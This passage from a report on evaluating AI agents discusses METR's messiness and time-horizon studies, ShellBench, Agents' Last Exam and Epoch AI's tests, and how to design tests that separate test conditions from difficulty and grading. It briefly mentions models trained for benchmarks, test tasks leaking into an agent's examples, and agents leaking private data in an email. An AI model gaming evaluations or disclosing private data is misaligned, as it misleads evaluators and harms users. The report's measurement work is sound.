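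Most other evidence on combined conditions is weaker. It comes from comparing tasks that differ in many ways at once.

### METR's messiness study

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) was an influential early attempt to measure how much such differences matter. The researchers, most of them at METR, tested models released from 2019 to early 2025 on 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning. They summarised each model's performance by its time horizon at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%.

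They also listed ways their tasks were easier than real work. A program scored every task, no task involved other agents, and few depended on a limited resource or carried a penalty for a single mistake. The environment rarely changed unless the agent changed it.

To see whether this mattered, two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks that took people a minute or more for the presence or absence of 16 "messiness" factors. Several factors correspond closely to test conditions:

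| Factor | When a task has it | Related test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | The agent must gather facts it could not be expected to know | Prepared materials |
| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter, even if the agent does nothing | Undisturbed environment |
| Unstated scoring rules | The instructions omit part of what counts, and this affects what the agent should do | Complete instructions |
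| No means of checking | The task provides no way to test an answer along the way | Feedback |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily restore the starting state | Restarts |
| Limited resource | Success depends on using something scarce wisely, such as a fixed number of guesses | Budget |

Other factors include competing against an opponent, coordinating with others in real time and facing an unusual constraint. Each factor present adds one point, so a task can score from 0 to 16. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which would make it messier than any task they tested.

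With task length controlled for, each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The score explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates that length did not.

This figure doesn't measure the effect of a condition, because the messy and clean tasks were different tasks. Messier tasks may also have been harder in ways that nobody labelled. Kwa and colleagues add that they chose the factors partly because they expected models to struggle with them, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. It is also unsafe to extend the line beyond the tasks tested, where it would put a task with a score of 12 about 70 points below the average one. The score is an equally weighted sum of the factors, so it can't show how they interact.

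Messiness lowered success rates but did not clearly slow their growth. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves.

One small experiment came closer to a matched comparison. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers, and the prompt called the relevant paper the "AR report". In the messier version, the files and folders had meaningless names and the prompt did not name the paper. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24. OpenAI's o1, however, succeeded in 50% of runs on the messier version and 34% on the original. In the original, it often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the paper used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. The experiment had only about a hundred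 runs, so the 16-point gain could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the mess made the task harder for o1, as it did for people.

### Knowing the project

Few benchmarks vary how well the worker knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories. The repository's maintainers had fixed the issues as part of their normal work, and skilled outside contractors who were new to the code attempted some of them.

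The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The range comes from only four comparisons, and in one of them the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it.

Three models released in 2024 also attempted the issues. Their success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. None of about 30 attempts at the ten-file task fully succeeded, although a maintainer would consider it trivial. Kwa and colleagues observed that the contractors often did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. A time horizon measured with outsiders is therefore weak evidence of how an agent compares with an employee who knows the project.

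The grading was also closer to real work than a set of automatic tests. Maintainers reviewed each solution as if deciding whether to merge it, meaning to accept it into the project:

| Score | Maintainer's judgment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incorrect, and needs a fundamental rewrite |
| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before merging |
| 0.75 | Has small blemishes, but could be merged |
| 1 | Could be merged as it is |

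Maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors who graded the same kind of work. Judging whether code is acceptable also seems to depend on knowing the project.

The experiment did not run automatic tests on the same solutions, so it can't show how often maintainers would reject code that passes its tests. In *PersonaCodeBench*, about a fifth of the runs that passed the tests failed the simulated user's other requirements, which gives a rough idea of how often this could happen.

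### The dispute over the messier half

METR's graph of rising time horizons became one of the most widely cited pieces of evidence on AI progress. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the main finding should have been the graph for the messier half of the tasks, where no model's success rate exceeded 30%. Witkin's reason is that METR itself had described messiness as capturing differences between its tasks and difficult real ones.

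There is a good case for giving that result more prominence, but 30% is not the completion rate on realistic work either. The figure reflects length as well as mess, because messier tasks tended to be longer and the messier half leaves out the 66 tasks that take people only seconds. By May 2025, success on messier tasks of less than an hour had risen by 40 percentage points, so it must have reached at least 40%. Either long tasks lower Witkin's figure or it covers only earlier models. The figure could also be too high for realistic work, since even the messier half had no task with more than 8 of the 16 factors.

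Witkin's other main objection is to the human completion times used to calculate time horizons. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its researchers' professional network, whom it paid by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most participants would still have earned more by working slowly. The contractors progressed slowly on METR's own issues, which supports his view that people with relevant experience would be faster.

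Defenders of the graph reply that inflated times would shift the whole curve without changing how quickly it rises. Witkin answers that the times may be more inflated for long tasks, because specialist knowledge could save much more time on them. Settling this would require timing specialists on the same tasks, and neither side has that data.

Thomas Kwa, one of the study's lead authors, accepted many of the limits in a January 2026 post for METR. The tasks need little background knowledge, are clearly defined and involve no interaction with people. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overestimate performance in real work.

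He also warned against reading a time horizon as the length of task people can safely delegate. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's suite is far too small to measure such high rates. Even its estimates for 50% success are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

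Kwa still stood by the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, as a measure of progress on software and research tasks. This claim is narrower than the one Witkin attacks, and the similar improvement on messy and clean tasks supports it. METR's later work on budgets suggests that many benchmarks may instead understate what agents can do by giving them too few tokens.

### Everyday requests in cluttered workspaces

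Newer benchmarks start from realistic tasks instead of labelling tidy ones. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks modelled on the most common kinds of request among over 10 million that people had sent to AI assistants. The typical request is 43 words long. The agent starts in a workspace with a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. Some of the files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails.

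The researchers made 84,600 attempts with 19 models, five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%. Even the best models failed to fully complete about four in ten attempts. The average pass rate for all models was 42.9%.

A strict grading rule explains a large part of these failures. Ninety of the tasks have a list of 5 to 13 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits a group's budget, timetable and diets, and name the files that determined the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent did not name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

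The rule is reasonable because the request asked for the files and a user may need them to check the answer. But grading only the choice of restaurant would give a much higher score for the same runs.

Safety criteria also lower the scores. An attempt fails if, for example, the agent discloses private information in an email. Koc and colleagues report that 40,871 attempts (48.3%) met every criterion for correct work. The average score is 42.9%, so the safety criteria lower it by about 5 points.

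Strict grading also magnifies the effect of other conditions. Suppose a task requires an agent to meet all eight criteria, and the agent meets each one 96% of the time, independently of the others. It passes 72% of tasks (0.96⁸). If clutter in the workspace lowers the rate for each criterion by 2 points, to 94%, the pass rate falls by 11 points, to 61%.

Some of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes. The grader was GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model that was also one of the leading models in the test. People rechecked a sample of its decisions on individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. One wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail a whole task, so the true pass rates may be somewhat higher, although wrong passes partly offset this.

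The headline scores also average over low, middle and high effort settings. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest, the best result of any model. For someone who always uses the highest setting, 66.4% is the more relevant figure.

ShellBench did not run the same tasks with only the relevant files, so its results don't show how much the clutter hurt performance. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), a press report, says that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. If so, the agent had the missing information but did not report it in about 44% of all failures. Clutter might still have made an important detail easier to overlook. Koc and colleagues are more cautious about the restaurant task, saying that the grading counts can't show which files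 an agent had read.

GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% in all three (pass^3). Rubio-Licht describes this as a fall in success rate from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated, but both figures come from the same three attempts. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge, which graded each one only once.

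### Professional assignments

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, produced much lower scores without making the conditions harsher. Its tasks come from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed in their jobs, in fields from law to manufacturing. Many of these projects had taken days or weeks. The best combination tested, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, completed 24.0% of the public tasks but had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench.

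The tests behind the 58-point difference have similarly generous conditions, so the difference is not clear evidence that performance drops between benchmarks and real work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) presented an earlier version of the result as such a drop. In Agents' Last Exam, a folder holds the input files, the necessary software is already installed, and reviewers check that the instructions give enough context. Each run can last five hours, and only 3.8% of runs reached that limit. Even if all of those runs had succeeded with more time, the average pass rate would have risen by less than 4 points.

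Many of the tasks involve graphical programs, which Terminal-Bench does not use, but this does not explain the difference either. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed only 23.3% of the tasks that an agent can attempt from a command line.

That leaves the tasks and the grading. Sun and colleagues looked for long assignments that require professional judgment, and they kept a group of especially hard ones to leave room for future progress. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attribute mainly to missing professional knowledge.

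A run passes only if it earns full credit. On the easiest group, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average score of 64.7 out of 100, well above its pass rate. Partial credit can be misleading, since a client may have no use for a partly finished machine part. For some tasks, the grader therefore applies a minimum requirement, such as a cutting path that doesn't make the machine collide with the part, and gives no credit to work that fails it.

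GPT-5.5 and the other models tested are no longer the strongest available. A newer model would probably complete more of the tasks, but the increase would come from a change in the agent, not in the test conditions.

### An employer's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria.

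A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of results from many benchmarks. An average of 65% is consistent with this finding, because one serious fault can make a piece of work unusable.

The use of old models can't explain these results, and the tasks are work that someone needed. The agents also had to gather their own context, so the prepared materials in ordinary benchmarks may account for some of the difference, but the type of work and the grading standard also differ. Hong and colleagues give three general reasons why agents do better on benchmarks than in real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over older models, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers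 sometimes train models for the test. None of these is an effect of a clean environment, complete instructions, retries or large budgets.

### How much of the gap comes from test conditions

| Test | Result | Conditions less generous than usual | Other reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, METR's own issues | Near zero on most issues | Brief issue descriptions, no knowledge of the project | Maintainers' standards, 2024 models |
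| Koc and colleagues, everyday requests | Best average 62.5% | Cluttered workspaces, short requests | All criteria required, safety criteria, judge errors |
| Sun and colleagues, professional projects | Best 24.0% | Few | Much harder tasks, full credit required, older models |
| Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI's work | Best average 65% of criteria | Agent has to gather context | Employee standard, work that is hard to grade |

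None of these tests ran the same tasks under both generous and realistic conditions, so none shows what share of its results the conditions explain. For Agents' Last Exam, the share is probably close to zero. For ShellBench and Epoch AI's tasks, it could be substantial, but published scores can't separate it from the effects of grading and difficulty.

A matched comparison in WorkWorlds suggests a plausible size for the effect of clutter. Giving agents access to a whole company's files instead of an expert's selection lowered the share of criteria they passed by 8.7 percentage points. An effect of that size on each criterion could lower ShellBench scores by many more points, because ShellBench requires every criterion to pass. Even so, this would not show that clutter caused most of ShellBench's failures, because the WorkWorlds agents also failed nearly a quarter of the criteria when experts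 had picked the files.

### Where deployment is kinder than the test

Many deployed agents get help that benchmarks leave out. A person may correct a misunderstanding, a company may build tools for its own work, and the agent may remember what it learned from earlier work. An agent's unaided score on a realistic task can therefore underestimate how well it will perform in deployment.

Human help can recover much of an agent's lost performance. In LHAW, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned a simulated user and recovered more than half of what it had lost to missing information on one benchmark. ShellBench and Agents' Last Exam give the agent a request and no human guidance, then grade what it produces.

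METR's repository test provides some field evidence on what such help costs. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution. If a maintainer delegates an issue and fixes it personally whenever the agent fails, delegation saves time when:

agent's chance of success > time to review ÷ time to do the work

To break even on time, an agent needs to succeed only about 18% of the time on an issue that takes 20 minutes to fix, but 70% of the time on a five-minute issue. An agent with a low completion rate can therefore still be useful on long tasks that are quick to check. The calculation leaves out the time needed to write the request, and review takes longer for harder issues. In this test, o1 would have saved little time. It did well on two of the five-minute issues but scored zero on both 20-minute ones.

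Kwa's post for METR suggests that human help may be less useful as agents take on longer work. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer. Measuring the benefit of human help would require detailed records of the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and making corrections.

Tools can matter as much as the model. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of coding tasks, the model GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness completed 19.1% of tasks with a minimal adapter (the software that connects the harness to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. A company that fits its tools to its work might see a similar improvement over a badly fitted test set-up, but it is unlikely to gain 54 points over a good one, because the minimal adapter was a serious handicap. In ShellBench, where all five harnesses were established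 products, the typical difference between the best and worst harness for the same model was 8.3 points.

Access to personal context could help with work that otherwise looks impossible to automate. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could complete software tasks that took an hour. One answer was that a model replying to a job offer does not know whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free. Connecting a calendar shows the model when they are free. Other context is harder to provide, because a reply may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded, and recording every conversation would raise privacy problems.

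Memory could fill some of these gaps over time, but tests of separate tasks can't measure how much. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues built a simplified version of OpenClaw without its long-term memory and user preferences. With GPT-5.5, the simplified version completed 23.0% of the tasks, compared with 21.1% for the full version. Each task was isolated, so there was nothing from earlier work to remember, and the result doesn't show that memory is useless. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) instead links professional assignments, so that an agent can use experience from one in the next.

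People at work can also accept results that a benchmark would mark as failures. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a customer-support benchmark in which the final database must match a stored answer exactly. An agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it with a nonstandard value. A colleague might understand that record, but a program that expects the standard value might not be able to process it.

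## Designing a test that separates the conditions

An evaluator has to design a test specifically to separate the effects of test conditions from those of difficulty and grading. The right design depends on how the score will be used, because a set-up that suits one use can mislead in another.

### What the score is for

A risk assessor wants to know the most a model could do, such as whether it could break into a company's network. Retries and large budgets are appropriate here because an attacker can keep trying, can usually tell when an attempt has worked, and needs only one success. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A test run this way estimates the upper limit of what the model can do, though better tools or more money might raise that estimate.

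A buyer who wants to know how often an agent will finish unsupervised work needs a deployment estimate, which comes from testing the agent with the files, instructions, attempts and limits it will have at work. If the work allows only one attempt, the same agent succeeds 20% of the time. The 89% figure would lead the buyer to expect far too much, though a risk assessor who used the 20% figure instead might clear a dangerous model.

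A developer choosing between two models needs to test both under the same conditions. Realism matters less, because conditions that raise both scores equally leave the difference unchanged. But any fixed set-up can favour one model over the other. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Fixed conditions can also mislead the developer about the size of the gap between two models. In WorkWorlds, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 was nearly twice as large when the agents had to find their own files.

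### Building the test

Suppose a company that manages rented flats wants an agent to handle tenants' repair requests overnight. The agent has to read each request, find the lease, check who pays and book a contractor.

The evaluator starts by drawing requests at random from the past year's records. Choosing the clearest ones would tidy the sample, and the test is meant to measure the effect of tidying. If some requests cannot be tested, the evaluator should record how many and why.

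For each request, the evaluator notes which difficulties came up: whether the tenant left out something important, whether an employee had to search for the lease, whether the booking site failed and how long the tenant could wait. These notes show how often each difficulty occurs, which is needed for the forecast. Two people should label some of the same requests to check that they agree.

Each request then becomes a pair of tasks with the same goal and the same grader. The realistic version keeps the tenant's own words, the company's folders as they stood that day and any faults in the records. The clean version attaches the right lease, fills in the missing details and removes the faults. Before any runs, a reviewer checks that both versions can be completed.

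Next, the evaluator fixes the model version, harness, reasoning effort and permissions, and writes down the planned analysis, including the smallest difference that would matter. The evaluator should run a small pilot before the main runs. In the pilot for *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) found that their rule for setting token limits left 7 of 11 tasks with too few tokens for a single model reply. They replaced the rule and logged the change before examining any affected results.

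The evaluator should run the two versions in random order over the same period, so that a provider's slowdown or unannounced model update is likely to affect both. Hua and Lian ran each agent on each task in blocks of four, with two runs under each condition. They also hid the condition from the grader.

Two checks can reveal faults in the test itself. One is a null test, which compares the clean version with itself as if it were two conditions. A difference too large to be chance means something other than the condition is changing the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test in its method for detecting changes in models. The other is to plant errors. Hua and Lian modified one file, deleted a piece of evidence, added a file the employee should not see and disguised a scoring file under another name. Their checks caught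 all four errors before any runs began.

### Testing several conditions together

To find out which condition caused a difference, the evaluator can use a factorial design. Nabi and colleagues ran a small one to study two changes: enforcing a token limit, and telling the agent about it. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair 136 short Python programs, four times each in every cell of this table:

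| | No tight limit | Limit of 1,532 tokens enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told about a limit | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| Agent told about the limit | 76.5% | 57.9% |

Enforcing the limit lowered the completion rate by 20 points when the agent didn't know about it. Telling the agent about the limit seemed to raise the rate by 3.0 points when the limit wasn't enforced and by 4.4 points when it was. The interaction is the difference between these two gains, only 1.4 points.

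Nabi and colleagues also tested a placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length that said the task was one of a batch. With the limit enforced and the placebo in the prompt, the agent completed 60.7%. Telling the agent about the budget therefore helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence. The same problem could arise when clean and realistic instructions differ in length or style as well as in completeness. Adding irrelevant text to the shorter version until the two are the same length would help to check for it.

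Four conditions at two levels each give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Running 200 tasks once in each would take 3,200 trials. Adding conditions or levels quickly enlarges the design. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors, two of them with three levels, for 144 combinations. Each combination ran only once, so the study doesn't directly show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

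A half fraction cuts the 16 combinations to eight. One way to choose them is to keep every combination with an even number of generous conditions. In this table, G means generous and R means realistic:

| Setting | Environment | Instructions | Attempts | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | R |
| 2 | G | G | R | R |
| 3 | G | R | G | R |
| 4 | G | R | R | G |
| 5 | R | G | G | R |
| 6 | R | G | R | G |
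| 7 | R | R | G | G |
| 8 | G | G | G | G |

To estimate the effect of a clean environment, the evaluator subtracts the average completion rate in settings 1, 5, 6 and 7 from the average in settings 2, 3, 4 and 8. Each of the other three conditions is generous in half of the settings in each group, so their separate effects cancel. The same method works for instructions, attempts and budget, and every trial contributes to all four estimates.

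However, the evaluator can't separate some interactions with this design. Suppose an agent runs out of tokens only when it has to search for files, which is an interaction between environment and budget. To detect this, the evaluator compares the settings where environment and budget match (1, 4, 5 and 8) with those where they differ (2, 3, 6 and 7). But instructions and attempts also match in settings 1, 4, 5 and 8 and differ in the others. If vague instructions did less harm when the agent could try again, the same comparison would include that effect too, and the evaluator would get one number for both interactions.

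The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes this design and gives the full list of interactions that it mixes together:

- environment and instructions with attempts and budget
- environment and attempts with instructions and budget
- environment and budget with instructions and attempts

The handbook's two remedies are to run the missing eight combinations, or to add just four to separate the interactions that involve one chosen condition. To study the environment, for example, the evaluator would repeat settings 1, 5, 6 and 7 with a clean environment. The half fraction also mixes each condition's own effect with the joint interaction of the other three, so its estimates of those effects are reliable only if that interaction is small.

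Testing many effects also increases the risk of false alarms. The half fraction gives four separate effects and three mixed interactions. If none were real, seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one apparent effect about 30% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by adjusting the results of every comparison, not just those the user might want to report.

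A buyer who needs only a forecast can skip the factorial design and run setting 1. The other settings are for finding out what to fix, for example whether the company would gain more from organising its folders or from raising the token limit.

### How many tasks

Suppose the repair company compares the fully clean and fully realistic versions, and expects these results from one trial of each version per task:

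| | Succeeds in the realistic version | Fails in the realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the clean version | 62% | 15% |
| Fails in the clean version | 6% | 17% |

The completion rates are 77% and 68%, so the condition effect is 9 points. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (80% power) at the 5% significance level. The approximate number of tasks is:

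n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the difference, 0.09, and V is the variance of the difference between two results. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. If the same tasks appear in both versions:

V = 0.15 + 0.06 − 0.09² ≈ 0.202, so n ≈ 200 paired tasks

If each version uses a different random group of tasks:

V = 0.77 × 0.23 + 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.395, so n ≈ 380 tasks in each group

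Pairing reduces the number of trials from about 760 to 400, and the number of different tasks from 760 to 200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing helps when the same tasks tend to be hard on both sides of a comparison, because subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation in difficulty.

Detecting a difference takes fewer pairs than measuring it precisely. With 200 pairs and these results, the 95% interval for the 9-point effect would run from about 3 to 15 points. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 860 pairs. With only 50 pairs, and 21% of tasks still changing result, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 17 points or more.

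### Repeated trials and clustering

Running each task several times is useful, but it is not the same as adding tasks. Suppose the company has 50 tasks and runs each version of each task four times. It then has 200 results per version, but the four results for any one task tend to be similar. Statisticians call such a group of results a cluster.

Miller calculates how much repeated trials improve the precision of a single score, assuming that the chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks. Running each task four times halves the variance, so 50 tasks with four trials each give as precise a score as 100 tasks with one. However many times the company repeats its 50 tasks, the score will never be more precise than one from 150 tasks run once each.

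Repeated trials are more useful for measuring a difference between conditions when the effect varies little from task to task. If clean conditions help about equally on every task, extra trials are nearly as useful as extra tasks. In WorkWorlds, the effects ranged from −13 to +27 points, which suggests that adding new tasks would be more useful than repeating existing ones.

To allow for clustering, the evaluator averages the trials for each task and version, subtracts one average from the other, and calculates the standard error from the resulting differences:

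standard error = standard deviation of the task differences / √(number of tasks)

With 50 tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task averages divided by √50, no matter how many trials each task had. If ten of the tasks are requests from the same building about the same lease, the evaluator should treat the building as the cluster.

Ignoring clusters can badly overstate precision. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a stated 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

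Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between tasks, which repeated trials can't remove.

### Weighting by the deployment mix

As with injected faults and missing information, a forecast should weight each result by how often that kind of request occurs. Suppose the agent completes 80% of every kind under clean conditions, and these are its results under realistic ones:

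| Kind of request | Completion rate | Share at company A | Share at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, lease attached | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Complete, agent must find the lease | 68% | 25% | 20% |
| Details missing, lease attached | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Details missing, agent must find the lease | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The forecast for company A is:

0.50 × 80% + 0.25 × 68% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.10 × 30% = 67.5%

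The same calculation for company B gives 53.6%. If the test had equal numbers of each kind, its unweighted average would be 57%, which is the wrong forecast for both companies.

With 50 tasks of each kind and one trial per task, the 95% interval for company A's forecast extends about 7 percentage points either way. The shares are uncertain too. If they come from a sample of 200 past requests, a share estimated at 10% could easily be 6% or 14%. They may also change once the agent is in use, for instance if tenants learn that it asks for missing details.

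The example also shows that no single discount can turn benchmark scores into forecasts. The agent's clean score is 80% at both companies, but the right discount is 12.5 points for company A and 26.4 for company B. Real effects also differ between agents, as in WorkWorlds, and some test conditions lower scores, as the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 did. A fixed discount would also be the same for an agent that asks good questions and one that guesses.

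### What existing standards require

Two widely used efforts to improve agent evaluation cover parts of this design. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues), based on a review of 17 benchmarks, lists requirements for people who build or use benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor and colleagues) is a shared system for running benchmarks and publishing the results.

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items: 20 on grading, 10 on tasks and 13 on reporting. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task problems in seven, grading problems in seven and reporting gaps in all ten.

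| Condition | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Files and software | Requires stated tool versions and no leftovers between runs; no item on who selected the files | Can run each task in its own container or virtual machine, with the benchmark's own files |
| Disturbances | Requires working tools and a set-up that does not change | Includes tasks on the open web and searches logs for obstacles, but plans no faults |
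| Instructions | Requires solvable tasks and, for some graders, a stated answer format; no item on missing information | Uses each benchmark's instructions and checks logs for violations and conflicts |
| Repeated attempts | No item on the number of attempts | Reports mostly single runs, because of cost |
| Budgets | No item on time, token or money limits | Reports costs and tokens, and enforces time limits where a benchmark has them |

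The checklist is meant to establish whether a benchmark measures the intended ability, so a benchmark could satisfy every item and still overstate how often an agent will succeed at work. A realistic test could also fail the checklist, which requires a set-up that doesn't change over time and gives a live website as an example of one that does. That requirement is reasonable, since Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, lowering one agent's score there by 28 points. Using a saved copy of a site and adding faults on a fixed schedule would meet the requirement while keeping some of the realism.

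The leaderboard's logs are more useful than its scores for studying test conditions. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that without the obstacle, the agent might have succeeded or might only have failed later. To find out, they would have had to save the agent and environment at that moment, correct the problem and continue the run, which they could not afford. A simpler way to answer a similar question is to run the whole task again without the obstacle.

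Through log analysis, Kapoor and colleagues also found that a ready-made agent from the τ-bench repository had real test tasks among its worked examples, a mistake that would not have been visible in the scores. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs, and they discarded the results.

### What to report

A report should describe all the test conditions, not only how someone selected the files. A short table is enough, shown here with the repair company's 200-task comparison as the example:

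| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast of unattended overnight work |
| Agent | Exact model version, harness, reasoning effort and permissions |
| Requests | 200 of 214 drawn at random; 14 dropped because records were missing |
| Environment | All folders an employee could see; faults as recorded |
| Instructions | Tenant's own words; nobody available to answer questions |
| Attempts | One, with no feedback from the grader |
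| Budget | 30 minutes and $2; 6% of trials reached a limit |
| Grading | Language model; people agreed with 94% of a sample |
| Result | Clean 77%, realistic 68%; paired difference 9 points (95% interval 3 to 15) |

If the evaluator repeats trials or weights the results, the table should also give the number of trials per task and the weights. Miller recommends stating the number of clusters as well as the number of questions, since many related questions can make a test look more precise than it is.

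### Cost, repeatability and grading

Realistic tests are expensive to build. The eight tasks in WorkWorlds took about 110 hours of experts' time and cost about $18,000. At the same cost per task, 200 tasks would come to about $450,000, although later tasks could reuse the same simulated company.

A business that tests an agent on its own past requests already has the files and often knows the right outcome, so it avoids much of this expense. If it only needs to forecast its completion rate, it can also leave out the clean versions. In the repair example, 200 realistic trials, half as many as in the paired test, would estimate that rate to within about 6.5 percentage points. The clean versions are worth running when the business wants to know how much its conditions lower the rate.

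Tests on live websites are harder to repeat, but a large, untidy environment can be as repeatable as a small one. Hua and Lian built PharmaCo's files three times and got identical copies. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to repeating realistic tests. Hua and Lian released a reference version based on a fictional company, so other researchers can test the method but can't fully repeat the PharmaCo experiment. A company can still use the results of its own private test, but outsiders have less reason to trust them.

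Grading is difficult because real requests often have several acceptable outcomes. Narrowing the request until only one answer is right would make grading easier but remove part of what the test is meant to measure. A detailed list of criteria, checked by people who know the work, is usually better.

An imperfect grader can still give a useful comparison if it makes the same kinds of mistake in both versions. Suppose it passes 90% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. A true difference of 9 points would then appear as 7.2 points:

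(0.90 − 0.10) × 9 = 7.2

Grading errors that differ between the versions are more dangerous because they can create an apparent difference where none exists. The evaluator should therefore check the grader against human judgments separately for each version, as Hua and Lian did.
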